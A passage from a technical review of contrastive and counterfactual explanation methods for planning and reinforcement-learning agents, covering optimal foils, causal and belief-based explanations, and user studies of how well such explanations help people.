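Here Q_t contains the learned values and Q_I the bonus for the actions the user suggested. If going up is worth 10 and going right is worth 7, the bonus for going right must be more than 3. The agent then chooses actions from Q_f in its usual way.

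The rewards that produce the bonus shrink with distance from the state the user asked about. They are multiplied by a weight

w = e^(−(d/σ)²),

where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly the effect fades. The weight is 1 at the state in question, about 0.37 at a distance of σ, and almost zero at 3σ. The foil therefore follows the suggestion at first and gradually returns to the learned policy.

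(The printed formula for these rewards subtracts the learned action's reward from the suggested action's. If the suggestion earns less, the result is a penalty instead of a bonus. The subtraction should presumably go the other way.)

The bonus encourages the suggested behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, because the agent may still choose another action if that earns more in the long run. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this an advantage because the foil then reflects how the agent makes decisions. It is also a weakness for a why-not question, because if the wall is further away than 3σ, the agent may turn back before reaching it, and the comparison will be with something the user didn't ask about. A temporal constraint would keep the agent going right until it reached the wall.

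The method explains the agent's choice more fully than a list of departures does. It simulates both policies, describes what happens in terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and reports the outcomes that only one of them produces. If only the suggested route passes the monster, and the designer has marked this as bad, the user can see what the agent was avoiding. Van der Waa and colleagues showed people sample explanations but did not report how well the computed foils followed users' suggestions.

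### The smallest change that meets a probability bound

Counting departures works less well when a policy chooses its actions at random, because two policies can make the same choices with slightly different probabilities. In *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) also measure the size of each change. They start with a policy that leads to a bad outcome too often and look for the smallest change that brings its probability down to a chosen limit.

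Their example is an impatient client applying for a bank loan. The client makes a mistake on the form 5 per cent of the time and then always ends up abandoning the application. Half of the correct applications come back for more work. At that point the client gives up with probability 0.7, and if they do resubmit, the bank rejects them with probability 0.2. The overall probability of ending without a loan is

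0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411.

The client only has to change one decision to reduce the probability of ending without a loan to 0.2. Giving up on reworking the application with probability 0.14 instead of 0.7 brings it slightly below that.

Whether this is the smallest change depends on the measure. Kobialka and colleagues add up three quantities: the number of states in which the policy changes, the average change over all states, and the largest change in any state. The change above is 0.56 in one state. The client could also meet the limit by changing three decisions by 0.51 each: giving up less often after a mistake, after a consultation and when reworking the application. This second strategy would count as smaller if only the largest change mattered, but the first is smaller on the combined measure and is also much easier to explain.

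Their method limits the probability of reaching a particular state, but an agent could use it with a temporal formula by adding the formula's automaton to the MDP and limiting the probability of a violation. Each original state may then appear in several versions, so the distance would need adjusting to avoid counting the same change once for each version.

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) starts instead from a single recorded run. Kobialka and colleagues describe this approach as looking for an alternative run that differs in at most k actions and relying on a causal model of the environment. Changing the whole policy requires no causal model, but the result is advice about future applications and cannot show how a particular past application would have turned out.

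Finding the smallest change is a difficult optimisation problem because it involves multiplying two unknowns, the probability of choosing each action and the probability of reaching the bad outcome afterwards. Kobialka and colleagues tested the search on models built from real records, with randomly generated starting policies. For two sets of bank loan applications, the search took about a second or less on average and about five seconds at most.

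Models of music-streaming sessions were much larger. With a tenth of the sessions, the program ran out of time on only 2 of 1,100 problems. With half of the sessions or more, it ran out of time on every problem with a limit of 0.2 or 0.3. In most of the problems it solved at those sizes, the starting policy already met the limit. The paper's claim that the method takes minutes on models with thousands of states therefore holds for the smaller streaming models but not for the larger ones.

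## Other answers to the same question: changed situations, causes and beliefs

Suppose the delivery robot takes the direct road to its depot on a day with heavy traffic. The trip costs 12, and the user asks, "Why didn't you go to the pharmacy first?" As before, the pharmacy route always costs 8 and the direct road costs 4 on average. The robot could not know about the traffic when it set out. If it compares its plan with the optimal foil, it answers that the pharmacy route costs 4 more on average.

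Other methods answer the same question differently because they change something else.

| Method | What changes | What stays the same | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal foil | The robot's behaviour | Its objective and the environment | "That route costs 8, and the direct road costs 4 on average." |
| Changed situation | The state the robot is in | Its policy | "I would have gone there if I'd had a report of heavy traffic." |
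| Changed environment | The rules of the environment | The way the robot learns or plans | "I would go there if the direct road were always busy." |
| Model reconciliation | The user's picture of the task | The robot's plan | "The direct road is clear on most days." |
| Causal model | One action, or the value of a variable | The causes and effects in the model | "The direct road usually gets me to the depot in time for my next delivery." |
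| Fixed luck | A few actions in one episode | The luck in that episode | "Today, that route would have saved 4." |
| Beliefs and preferences | Nothing | The record of the decision | "The direct road was open, and I prefer it." |

All these answers can be true together.

Few methods for explaining trained agents are counterfactual, meaning that they look for a change in the agent's input that would change its action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024, describes such methods as under-represented. It lists 88 papers that instead make the policy itself readable, for example as a decision tree or a set of rules. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had also found few counterfactual methods, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin,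 Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) still describes them as limited and confined to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Changed situations

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) explains the choices of agents that play Atari games from the screen image. The user picks an action the agent didn't take, and the system changes the image slightly so that the agent takes it. In one frame of *Space Invaders*, the agent moves left and shoots. When the system removes one enemy from the image, the agent moves right instead, so the user can see that this enemy affected the choice.

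An earlier method that Olson and colleagues tried filled the altered images with specks like television snow. To produce realistic images, they train several neural networks on recordings of the agent's play:

1. An encoder compresses each image into a short code. Another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from the code, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. The code then describes the scene without the details that determine the agent's choice.
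2. A generator learns to rebuild the image from the code and the agent's action probabilities.
3. To alter an image, the system adjusts the agent's internal representation of it until the requested action becomes more likely. The generator then combines the new action probabilities with the original code.

This method requires access to the agent's network, but not to its reward function or a model of the game. Olson and colleagues intend it to help people decide whether to accept a trained agent. For example, if changing the number in the score display changed the agent's action, the user would know that the agent was responding to the wrong thing. An optimal foil might not reveal this, because an agent can play well even when it responds to the wrong things.

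The altered image explains only one decision, and Olson and colleagues leave the long-term effects of a policy to future work. In the altered situation, the delivery robot may turn towards the pharmacy but not complete the trip.

An agent can also describe all the situations in which it would take the other action. Olson and colleagues cite Hayes and Shah (2017) for explaining policies with predicates that people can interpret. The delivery robot might say, "I go to the pharmacy first when there is a report of heavy traffic or when I have a prescription to collect." The user learns more from this than from a single altered state, but someone has to supply predicates such as "has a prescription".

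Some altered states could never occur. Gajcin and colleagues tested four methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. One method, GANterfactual-RL, generates altered states from recorded data, and only 82 per cent of those states met basic constraints, such as a station having no more bikes than it can hold. The other three methods, all versions of RACCER, search for states that the agent can reach in the simulator, and all their states met the constraints.

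RACCER's three versions took an average of between 35 and 191 seconds to find each state. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, but first needed more than half a day of training.

One version of RACCER searches ahead for a state in which the agent would choose differently. Another goes back several steps and searches for different past actions that would have led to such a state. Using the second version, the delivery robot might reply, "If I had accepted the prescription order this morning, I would have gone to the pharmacy first."

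In the bike-sharing test, any change in the agent's action counted as a success, because there were too many possible actions to test each one. The results therefore don't show how well the methods find a state that leads to the action a user asks about.

### Changed environments and mistaken users

Users sometimes ask a why-not question because they don't know a rule of the environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a taxi that drives to a fuel station before it collects its passenger. The user doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel and expects it to drive straight to the passenger.

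The system looks for a change to the environment that would make the taxi do what the user expected. It first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it. The taxi still goes to the fuel station, so the walls don't explain the difference. The system then lets the taxi drive without fuel and retrains it again. This time the taxi heads straight for the passenger, so the explanation is that the taxi needs fuel.

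An optimal foil could show this user how much reward the taxi would lose by collecting the passenger first, but the user would not understand where the loss came from.

Finkelstein and colleagues call such changes transforms. A transform can hide part of the state, drop one of an action's preconditions or effects, or add a precondition that the user may wrongly assume. It can also remove chance by keeping only one outcome of each action, and this kind suits the question about the pharmacy. If the direct road always had light traffic, the robot would still take it, at a cost of 2. If the road always had heavy traffic, taking it would cost 12, so the robot would go by the pharmacy at a cost of 8. The user may therefore have thought that the road always had heavy traffic.

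The system needs a description of the environment, which can be incomplete and leave out the exact probabilities. It also needs a list of possible transforms and the agent's learning algorithm, because the agent has to learn again after each change. Ten transforms can be combined in 1,024 ways, so the search has to be selective.

A transform can produce the behaviour the user expected even if the user knew about the rule it removes. For example, the user may know that taxis need fuel but think that this one had enough. Finkelstein and colleagues claim only that the transform is consistent with the user's expectation, and they point out that the transform has to mean something to the user.

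In model reconciliation (Chakraborti and colleagues, 2017), the agent compares its own model of the task with the user's and corrects the differences that make its plan look wrong. Suppose the user thinks that the direct road always costs 12, which makes the pharmacy route look better. The robot can explain its choice of the direct road by saying that the road costs 2 on most days. It doesn't need to correct a mistaken belief about the depot's opening hours if that belief has no effect on the choice of route.

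This is more useful than an optimal foil when the user has the facts wrong. Someone who thinks the direct road always costs 12 has no reason to accept an average of 4 until the robot explains where that average comes from. But the agent has to know what the user believes, and usually it can only guess. If the user knows all the costs but needs medicine urgently, there is no mistake to correct, and the cost of the detour is the more useful answer.

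### Causes

A causal explanation tells the user what an action leads to. The method Madumal and colleagues developed in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) uses a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. Because the effects also depend on the agent's action, a variable can have a different equation for each action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) defines the full model as having one equation for every combination of action and variable, so four actions and nine variables require 36 equations.

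To answer "Why not B?", the system calculates the variables' values after the agent's actual action and the values they would have had after B. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the second set a counterfactual instantiation. The system then finds the differences and puts them into a sentence template (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). For example, the delivery robot might say that the direct road usually gets it to the depot earlier, which lets it start its next delivery on time. Such an explanation helps a user who doesn't know what a cost of 4 represents.

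The system learns the equations while the agent trains, but a designer must first specify which variables affect which. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the designer forgets that the arrival time affects the next delivery, the explanation will leave out this effect. The comparison also covers only a single action, so it doesn't work out the best the robot could have done after turning towards the pharmacy.

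Some robots have no objective to optimise. Many of them use a behaviour tree, a branching program that the robot runs repeatedly from the root. The leaves check conditions or perform actions, and the nodes above them control the order. For example, a sequence node runs its branches from left to right until one fails, and a fallback node runs them until one succeeds. Since the robot doesn't compare scores, an optimal foil would not describe how it chose.

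Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, build a causal model from a behaviour tree. They know of no earlier causal explanations for behaviour trees except those generated by language models. Their model has variables for whether each node ran, how it ended and what it decided. The tree's structure supplies many of the equations. For example, the second branch of a sequence runs only if the first succeeds. A designer specifies which facts each node reads or changes, and how those facts affect each other.

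To answer "Why A rather than B?", the system restores the recorded values from the moment of the decision. It then changes one variable at a time and checks whether the robot would have done B. If no single change is enough, it tries pairs, then larger groups up to a set limit.

In one example, a person doing a memory exercise with a robot repeats a sequence of symbols incorrectly. The robot ends the task, and a carer asks why it didn't show the sequence again. The system replies that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have shown the sequence again at 0.7 or below. If the carer then asks why the level was 0.8, the system can use its record of earlier states to trace the frustration to its causes, which may include the robot's earlier decisions.

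Love and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of this exercise, using a tree with 33 nodes. They changed one characteristic of the simulated person, such as memory or attention, and asked the system to explain the first difference in the robot's behaviour. The changed characteristic was among the explanations in all 196 cases where the behaviour differed, and no answer took longer than 1.3 seconds.

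This was an easy test, because the search tries every relevant single change in a model built from the same rules as the simulation. The result shows that the program works correctly when its causal model is right, but not how well it would work if the designer had made mistakes in the model. The program also returned nearly ten explanations per question on average, and as many as 37, without indicating which would be most useful.

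Love and colleagues gave the same information to two language models, which identified the changed characteristic in 6 to 53 per cent of cases. Both were small, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and had to answer from a single prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger or newer models.

### The same luck with different actions

The search through a behaviour tree assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. When results depend on chance, a user may want to know what a different action would have led to under the same chance events. On the day of heavy traffic, the pharmacy route would have cost 8 instead of 12, even though it was worse by 4 on average.

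This example is simple because the traffic doesn't depend on the robot's route. In most cases, transition probabilities alone don't determine what another action would have led to. Suppose half of all patients recover if they take drug A, half recover if they take drug B, and a patient who took A has not recovered. B would not have helped if the same patients respond to both drugs, but it would have worked if each patient responds to exactly one, and the probabilities are the same in either case.

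Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore add a causal model of luck to the MDP. Each possible next state s receives a score, and the state with the highest score occurs:

sₜ₊₁ = argmax over s of [log P(s | sₜ, aₜ) + Uₜ,ₛ].

The Uₜ,ₛ represent luck. They are independent random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution, so each state occurs with its probability in the MDP. After observing what happened, the system samples sets of these numbers that would have produced the same result, then keeps them fixed and changes the action.

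If the two drugs are equally effective, the scores don't change, so the model implies that the patient would not have recovered with B either. If 80 per cent of patients recover with B, this patient would have had a 60 per cent chance of recovering with it. In this model, everyone who recovers with A would also recover with B, so the extra 30 per cent who recover with B must be among the 50 per cent whom A fails to help (0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6).

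The general property, called counterfactual stability, is that the outcome changes only to a state that the new action has made more likely relative to the outcome that occurred. The assumption is reasonable, but the recorded data cannot confirm it. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model.

The method then looks for the best way to change at most k of the actions in the episode. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward that the agent could have earned from state s with r steps and c changes left. Let a be the action it actually took at that step, and let P_τ be the transition probabilities after adjusting for the observed luck. Then h(s, r, c) is the larger of two values:

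- R(s, a) + Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c), if the agent keeps the original action;
- the maximum over all other actions b of R(s, b) + Σ P_τ(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1), if it uses up one of its changes.

When c is 0, only the first option remains. The program works backwards from the last step. Its state includes the number of changes used so far, much as a product MDP includes the state of an automaton. With n states, m actions and T steps, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n²mTk.

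The result is a policy instead of a fixed list of actions, because the observed outcome doesn't fully determine the luck, and different samples of luck can lead to different alternative episodes.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people who each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions of therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were 11 themes that the therapist could choose for a session. Changing up to three themes would have made little difference to most patients, but the improvement would have been more than 3 per cent for a fifth of patients.

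For one patient it was 9.5 per cent. The program recommended replacing some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which works on patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which encourages people to be more active. It recommended this particularly when the patient was beginning to get worse. A clinical psychologist considered this sensible, because cognitive restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

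The model treats chance outcomes in different sessions as independent, so it cannot represent a patient who consistently responds badly to one theme. A therapist who knew the patient might therefore have good reason to disagree with the recommendation.

This kind of answer is better than an optimal foil for someone reviewing a bad outcome who wants to know whether different actions would have prevented it. It doesn't reliably show whether the original decision was a mistake because, as Tsirtsis and colleagues point out, even an optimal policy can choose actions that look suboptimal in retrospect.

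In their simulated tests, the relative improvement was larger when the environment was less predictable. They suggest that the explanations may be more useful in such environments to someone who wants to make better decisions. However, part of the improvement comes from knowing how chance events turned out, which nobody will know in advance next time.

The program also chooses which actions to change, so its answer may not involve the pharmacy at all. To answer the user's question, an agent could track progress towards φ instead of counting changes, while still using the adjusted probabilities. It would then find the best it could have done that day while satisfying the user's request.

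### Beliefs and preferences

Some agents follow a program written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, explains these agents' choices by selecting the relevant reasons from the program, and knows of no earlier work that does this for their actions. The method needs only the program and a record of what the agent did and which conditions were true, so it doesn't have to compute another plan.

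The program takes the form of a tree of goals. Some goals require the agent to complete all their branches, while others let it choose one. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three options:

- It can get free coffee from the kitchen, using its own staff card or a colleague's.
- It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is there.
- It can buy good but expensive coffee from a shop.

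The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Ann is out, but a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. If the user asks only "Why did you get your own card?", the full answer contains six reasons:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

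Winikoff uses the foil to filter the reasons in an explanation. The method finds the point in the tree where the paths to the agent's action and the foil separate, and removes the reasons that apply only above that point. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, because Winikoff assumes the user would have asked about any earlier action that was unexpected. For example, if the user asks why the agent didn't get a colleague's card, only two reasons remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

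When the user doesn't name a foil, the method finds all the valid ones and includes every reason relevant to at least one of them. Ideally, a valid foil is an action that the agent did not perform but could have performed instead of the one the user asks about. Checking this properly would require searching other possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The paths to the two actions must separate at a goal that lets the agent choose one branch, and each action must be a possible first step of its branch.

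Getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop are therefore valid foils for the agent getting its own card, but paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have to go there first.

The test doesn't check whether the conditions for the foil were true, so going to Ann's office counts as valid even though she was out. This is useful because the user may not know she was out, and the method can give her absence as a reason.

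The filter works less well for this foil. Under Winikoff's definition, the answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of going to Ann's office?" contains all six original reasons. They include the agent's preferences for its own card over a colleague's and for the kitchen over the shop, neither of which explains why it didn't go to the office. A stricter filter would compare only the kitchen and office branches at the point where they separate.

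For an agent of this kind, the reasons come from the program that made the decision, so they describe its choice more directly than a foil computed afterwards. But this basic form doesn't represent how strong a preference is, so the agent can say that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, but not how much cheaper the shop would have to be for it to choose shop coffee. Users who want to know how much worse the plan would be if it met their request still need a comparison with an optimal foil.

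## What studies with people have found

People can't always use a correct explanation, so researchers have tested some of these methods on people. The studies measure which explanations participants prefer, how well they think they understand the agent, whether they can predict what it will or can do, and whether the explanations help them judge its decisions. These outcomes don't always improve together. In one study, participants answered about five times as many questions correctly with one kind of explanation as with another, but rated the two only slightly differently.

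### Which explanations people prefer

In a pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people read pairs of sample explanations from the agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. They chose the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent. The explanations covered either the next action or the whole policy, and listed either every expected consequence or only the differences from the agent's second-best action or policy.

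Participants then said what had guided their choices: the explanation's length, how much information it gave, whether it addressed actions or strategies, and whether it addressed near or distant consequences. They preferred explanations that covered the policy and gave ample information.

The first preference mildly supports comparing whole behaviours instead of single actions. But the best next action was obvious in most of the examples, and the researchers suspect this made explanations of a single action seem trivial. The second preference fits poorly with contrastive explanation, since this method uses contrast partly to shorten the answer. The reported results don't show whether people liked the contrastive explanations better, and the survey didn't test whether people learned anything from the explanations they preferred.

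### How well people think they understand

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the shopping robot's answers in 2019 on 89 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read five conversations with the robot, in one of three versions:

- The full version described the alternative and the rule it would break in ordinary English.
- The raw version had the same content but inserted the formulas almost word for word, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".
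- The verdict version, which the researchers wrote by hand, said only that the alternative was impossible or would have broken more important rules.

After each conversation, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms. The full version scored significantly higher than each of the others on both measures of understanding. The version people read accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the understanding ratings and 12 per cent of the variation in trust.

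The raw version was the only one that the full version clearly beat on trust. The full version's advantage over the verdict version narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), although the paper reports its hypothesis about trust as confirmed.

The full and raw versions had the same content, so the difference in their results comes from the wording. The full and verdict versions differ in wording, length and detail, so comparing them cannot show which of these helped. The raw version described the foil and the broken rule but did no better than a bare verdict. With about 30 people per version, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the result suggests that a foil is of little use to people unless the system describes it in readable English.

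All these results are self-ratings, which don't directly test whether readers understood the explanations. In one conversation, the user asks why the robot bought the glasses. In the full version, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and the reader has to infer that it had no reason to prefer the glasses to the watch. In the verdict version, the robot says this more directly: "For no rule-related reason." A follow-up question, such as whether the robot would have been just as willing to buy the watch, could have shown which readers understood.

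### Predicting what the agent can do

Boggess and colleagues tested understanding by asking 88 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to judge whether a team of robots could carry out a given plan. Participants first saw a plan that the team could carry out, another that it couldn't, and an explanation of why the second plan failed. They then judged a third plan, with a bonus for correct answers. Each person answered four questions with the new explanations and four of similar difficulty with explanations from a baseline, an adapted version of the missing-precondition method.

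Participants averaged 3.1 correct answers out of 4 with the new explanations and 0.6 with the baseline. The baseline score is surprisingly low, since the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not sure", and guessing at random between "yes" and "no" would average 2.

The paper's example shows how the baseline could mislead people. For the rescue plan that starts with the obstacle, the baseline leaves out the second fault, which is that robot I needs help with the victim. In the third plan, the robots put out the fire first, but robot I still attempts the rescue alone. A careful reader of the baseline would wrongly answer "yes" to the question about this third plan. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could answer it correctly without knowing the second fault.

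The baseline stops at the first fault, but that doesn't account for the whole gap, because two of the four failed plans in each set had only one fault. Even if every correct baseline answer came from those two, participants got no more than 30 per cent of them right. The baseline could also miss the need for two robots to cooperate, and the researchers had limited its samples to what the trained team does, so it could no longer test what the environment allows. The study therefore shows that people do much better with complete reasons than with incomplete ones, but not that the new method explains the same reasons more clearly.

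Participants also rated both kinds of explanation on seven statements. The new explanations scored higher on average for all seven. The differences were significant but small for four: understanding, satisfaction, detail and helping people know how to answer.

One of the other three statements was that the explanations gave all the information needed to answer the questions. Its ratings did not differ significantly, even though the baseline left out essential information. People apparently found it hard to notice what an explanation omitted, so high ratings, such as those for the shopping robot, are weak evidence that people have understood.

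### Predicting what the agent will do

A contrastive explanation can also describe how an agent's behaviour differs from something the user already knows. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether such explanations make an agent easier to predict.

In one study, an agent moved around a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Participants saw its policy as a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A complete tree gave the agent's action at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree ended some branches with "same as Alice". Alice was another player, whose rule participants had memorised. She went up if her vertical position was below 10 and down otherwise, and stayed put if that move was blocked. Participants then predicted the agent's action at a marked square.

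Contrastive explanations are often shorter, so the researchers controlled for size. Small trees had four or five endings and large trees had nine or ten. For each combination of sizes, participants made predictions with both kinds of tree.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
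| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |

When the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive tree, it was faster to use, easier to use, or both. When the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete tree, it still had no significant advantage. Accuracy tended to be higher with it then, but none of the differences in accuracy were significant.

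Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may find it tiring to keep the contrast in mind. Nearly everyone could recall Alice's rule when tested, so forgetting it is an unlikely explanation. They also expect contrast to help more when a complete description is too large to follow, but they could not test this because every tree had to fit on a screen. They excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results apply mainly to people who are comfortable with this kind of task.

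This is the most direct evidence against assuming that contrast always helps, but it doesn't test contrast as an answer to a why-not question. The trees describe what the agent does, not why. The researchers generated the policies from random rules, so the agent had no objective that could justify its choices. The contrast was with a rule that participants had just learned, whereas someone who asks why the robot didn't go to the pharmacy already has an alternative in mind.

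The result does bear on how to present a foil. If a system describes only how the foil differs from the original plan, the user has to remember the original and fill in the rest. If both plans are short, it is probably better to show both in full and highlight the differences.

Narayanan and colleagues also cite a more favourable result from Amitai and Amir, who found that people were better at picking the stronger of two agents from a summary of where the agents disagreed than from a separate summary of each agent. The difference in results may come from the tasks. People need to know only where two agents differ to choose between them, but they need to know what an agent does everywhere to predict its next move. Answering a why-not question is closer to choosing between agents than to predicting a move.

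### Judging whether the agent's plan is right

The study in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* tested whether explanations help people decide whether to accept a plan. It used the robot that crosses a building while balancing travel time, collisions and intrusion on people. Each participant received preferences expressed as prices, such as 1 dollar per second of travel time, and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. Half of the routes were the best available, and the robot had planned the other half with different priorities.

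The researchers recruited 106 people from Mechanical Turk and excluded 7 who failed checks on their understanding of the task. The 49 people in the control group saw the route on a map with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw explanations that compared the route with one to three alternatives. Everyone judged three routes, which gave 297 answers.

The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with explanations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. For a typical participant and question, its regression implies the following chances of a correct judgement:

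| Robot's route | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people were slightly worse than chance at recognising a route that didn't suit them. They were about as confident in these judgements as in their others, at around 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points.

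The explanations made the task easier. Suppose the robot says it rejected a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher. At 1 dollar per second, the shorter route saves 300 dollars. At 500 dollars per collision, the extra risk costs 0.4 × 500 = 200 dollars. The rejected route is 100 dollars better, so the participant knows the robot's choice was wrong for them. Someone in the control group would have had to find that route on the map and estimate its costs.

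The benefit may therefore come from seeing good alternatives rather than from the robot's explanation of why it rejected them. Either way, it helps a user who has to accept or reject a plan. A study could separate the two effects by giving one group the same alternatives and costs without the explanatory sentences.

### Whether explanations make people too trusting

An explanation can also cause over-reliance by persuading people to accept a plan they should reject. The analysis found no significant difference between how much explanations helped participants on routes that suited them and on routes that didn't. If the explanations had only made the building robot more convincing, participants would have improved on the first kind of route and got worse on the second.

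This result is encouraging, but it doesn't fully test over-reliance. With 297 answers, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also knew that the robot's priorities might differ from theirs, had exact prices, and could use a calculator. Few people know what they would pay to keep a robot from driving past their office. Users with only a rough idea of their preferences, and no reason to doubt the robot, may check its claims less carefully.

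The explanations were also accurate, so the study did not test whether people would notice a mistake in the robot's figures, such as an inflated travel time for the alternative.

### Asking questions and using the answers

In the studies so far, the researchers chose the questions. Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could understand the drop-down menus in ASQ-IT, the system that finds clips of an agent's past behaviour. They recruited 40 people and excluded two who finished unusually quickly. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched video clips to queries, written descriptions to queries, and queries to written descriptions.

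Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent correct answers. Participants did significantly better than this on every question, and about 90 per cent answered correctly on four of the six. They rated the system as effective overall but were neutral about its efficiency, and several asked for a simpler interface.

About 90 per cent of the wrong answers had one of two causes. Some people confused a car that was behind another with one that was in front. Others misunderstood the constraint on what happens between the start and end of a clip, usually by ignoring it. This second mistake matters for why-not questions because that constraint often expresses what the user cares about. "Change lanes" and "change lanes while staying behind another car" can have the same start and end states but different optimal foils. The test was easier than real use, since participants recognised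 a suitable query instead of composing one.

A second study, with 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning, tested whether the answers help people find faults. The students investigated a simulated car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, after which it tried to crash. Eight searched for clips with ASQ-IT, and the other five watched clips that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had selected as important. The students first guessed the trigger from two videos, then used their system to test their guesses. The researchers scored the students' answers from 0 to 3.

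| System | Average score for first guesses | Average final score | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

These scores are weak evidence for the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see in ASQ-IT. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, and the HIGHLIGHTS group made better first guesses. The scoring also exaggerates that group's decline. A student could earn 2 points at first by including the exact trigger among several guesses, but a score of 2 was impossible for the final answer because it had to be a single guess.

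Six of the eight students using ASQ-IT revised their first guesses, and four of those six improved their scores. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user revised a guess, and three gave up the correct trigger for a broader one. They complained that they couldn't find clips that would prove a guess wrong. An ASQ-IT user whose guess involved lane 2 could test it by asking for clips of the car in other lanes.

One ASQ-IT user asked questions and still became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. Amitai and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that interaction reduces over-reliance, but their own study was too small to test this.

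Another student specified an end state to test whether the car could reach it or would crash trying. The student wanted to know what would happen under a constraint, and the experimenter had to explain that ASQ-IT couldn't show this.

The replanning system from the warehouse example uses colours to mark the actions it has added, removed or moved to a different time. Its designers watched people question plans repeatedly, and they report that these users quickly arrived at the plans they wanted. This suggests that people can improve a plan by questioning it. It is weaker evidence that the questioning helps them understand the plan, because someone can keep adding constraints until a plan looks right without learning why the planner preferred the original.

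### Whether the foil has to be optimal

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using an optimal foil. For the building robot, one group saw Pareto-optimal alternatives and the other saw none. In the shopping study, both versions that described a foil used the same one. The requests in Boggess and colleagues' study were all infeasible, so there was no foil to optimise. In the maze, Alice's rule was a fixed point of comparison, and ASQ-IT shows only actual behaviour. When Kasenberg and colleagues introduced their method for temporal-logic planners in 2020, they illustrated it with example conversations in the shop.

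The mathematical argument for an optimal foil doesn't depend on such a study, but users may not realise that the foil is the best one available. A user who is told "I could have gone to the pharmacy first, but it would have cost 8 instead of 4" could take 8 as the cost of one example route rather than the lowest possible cost, and wonder whether the robot had looked for a better route.

An experiment could test this by having three groups ask the delivery robot the same question. The robot would tell the first group that the pharmacy route costs 8. It would tell the second group the same and add that no route by the pharmacy costs less. It would tell the third group only about the slow road, which brings the cost to 12. If the visit is worth 6 to every participant, the first two groups should ask for the detour, since it adds only 4 to the cost. The third group would see an extra cost of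 8 and probably decline, even though a worthwhile route exists. Comparing the first and third groups would measure how much an optimal foil improves decisions, and comparing the first two would show whether people need the robot to tell them that the foil is optimal.
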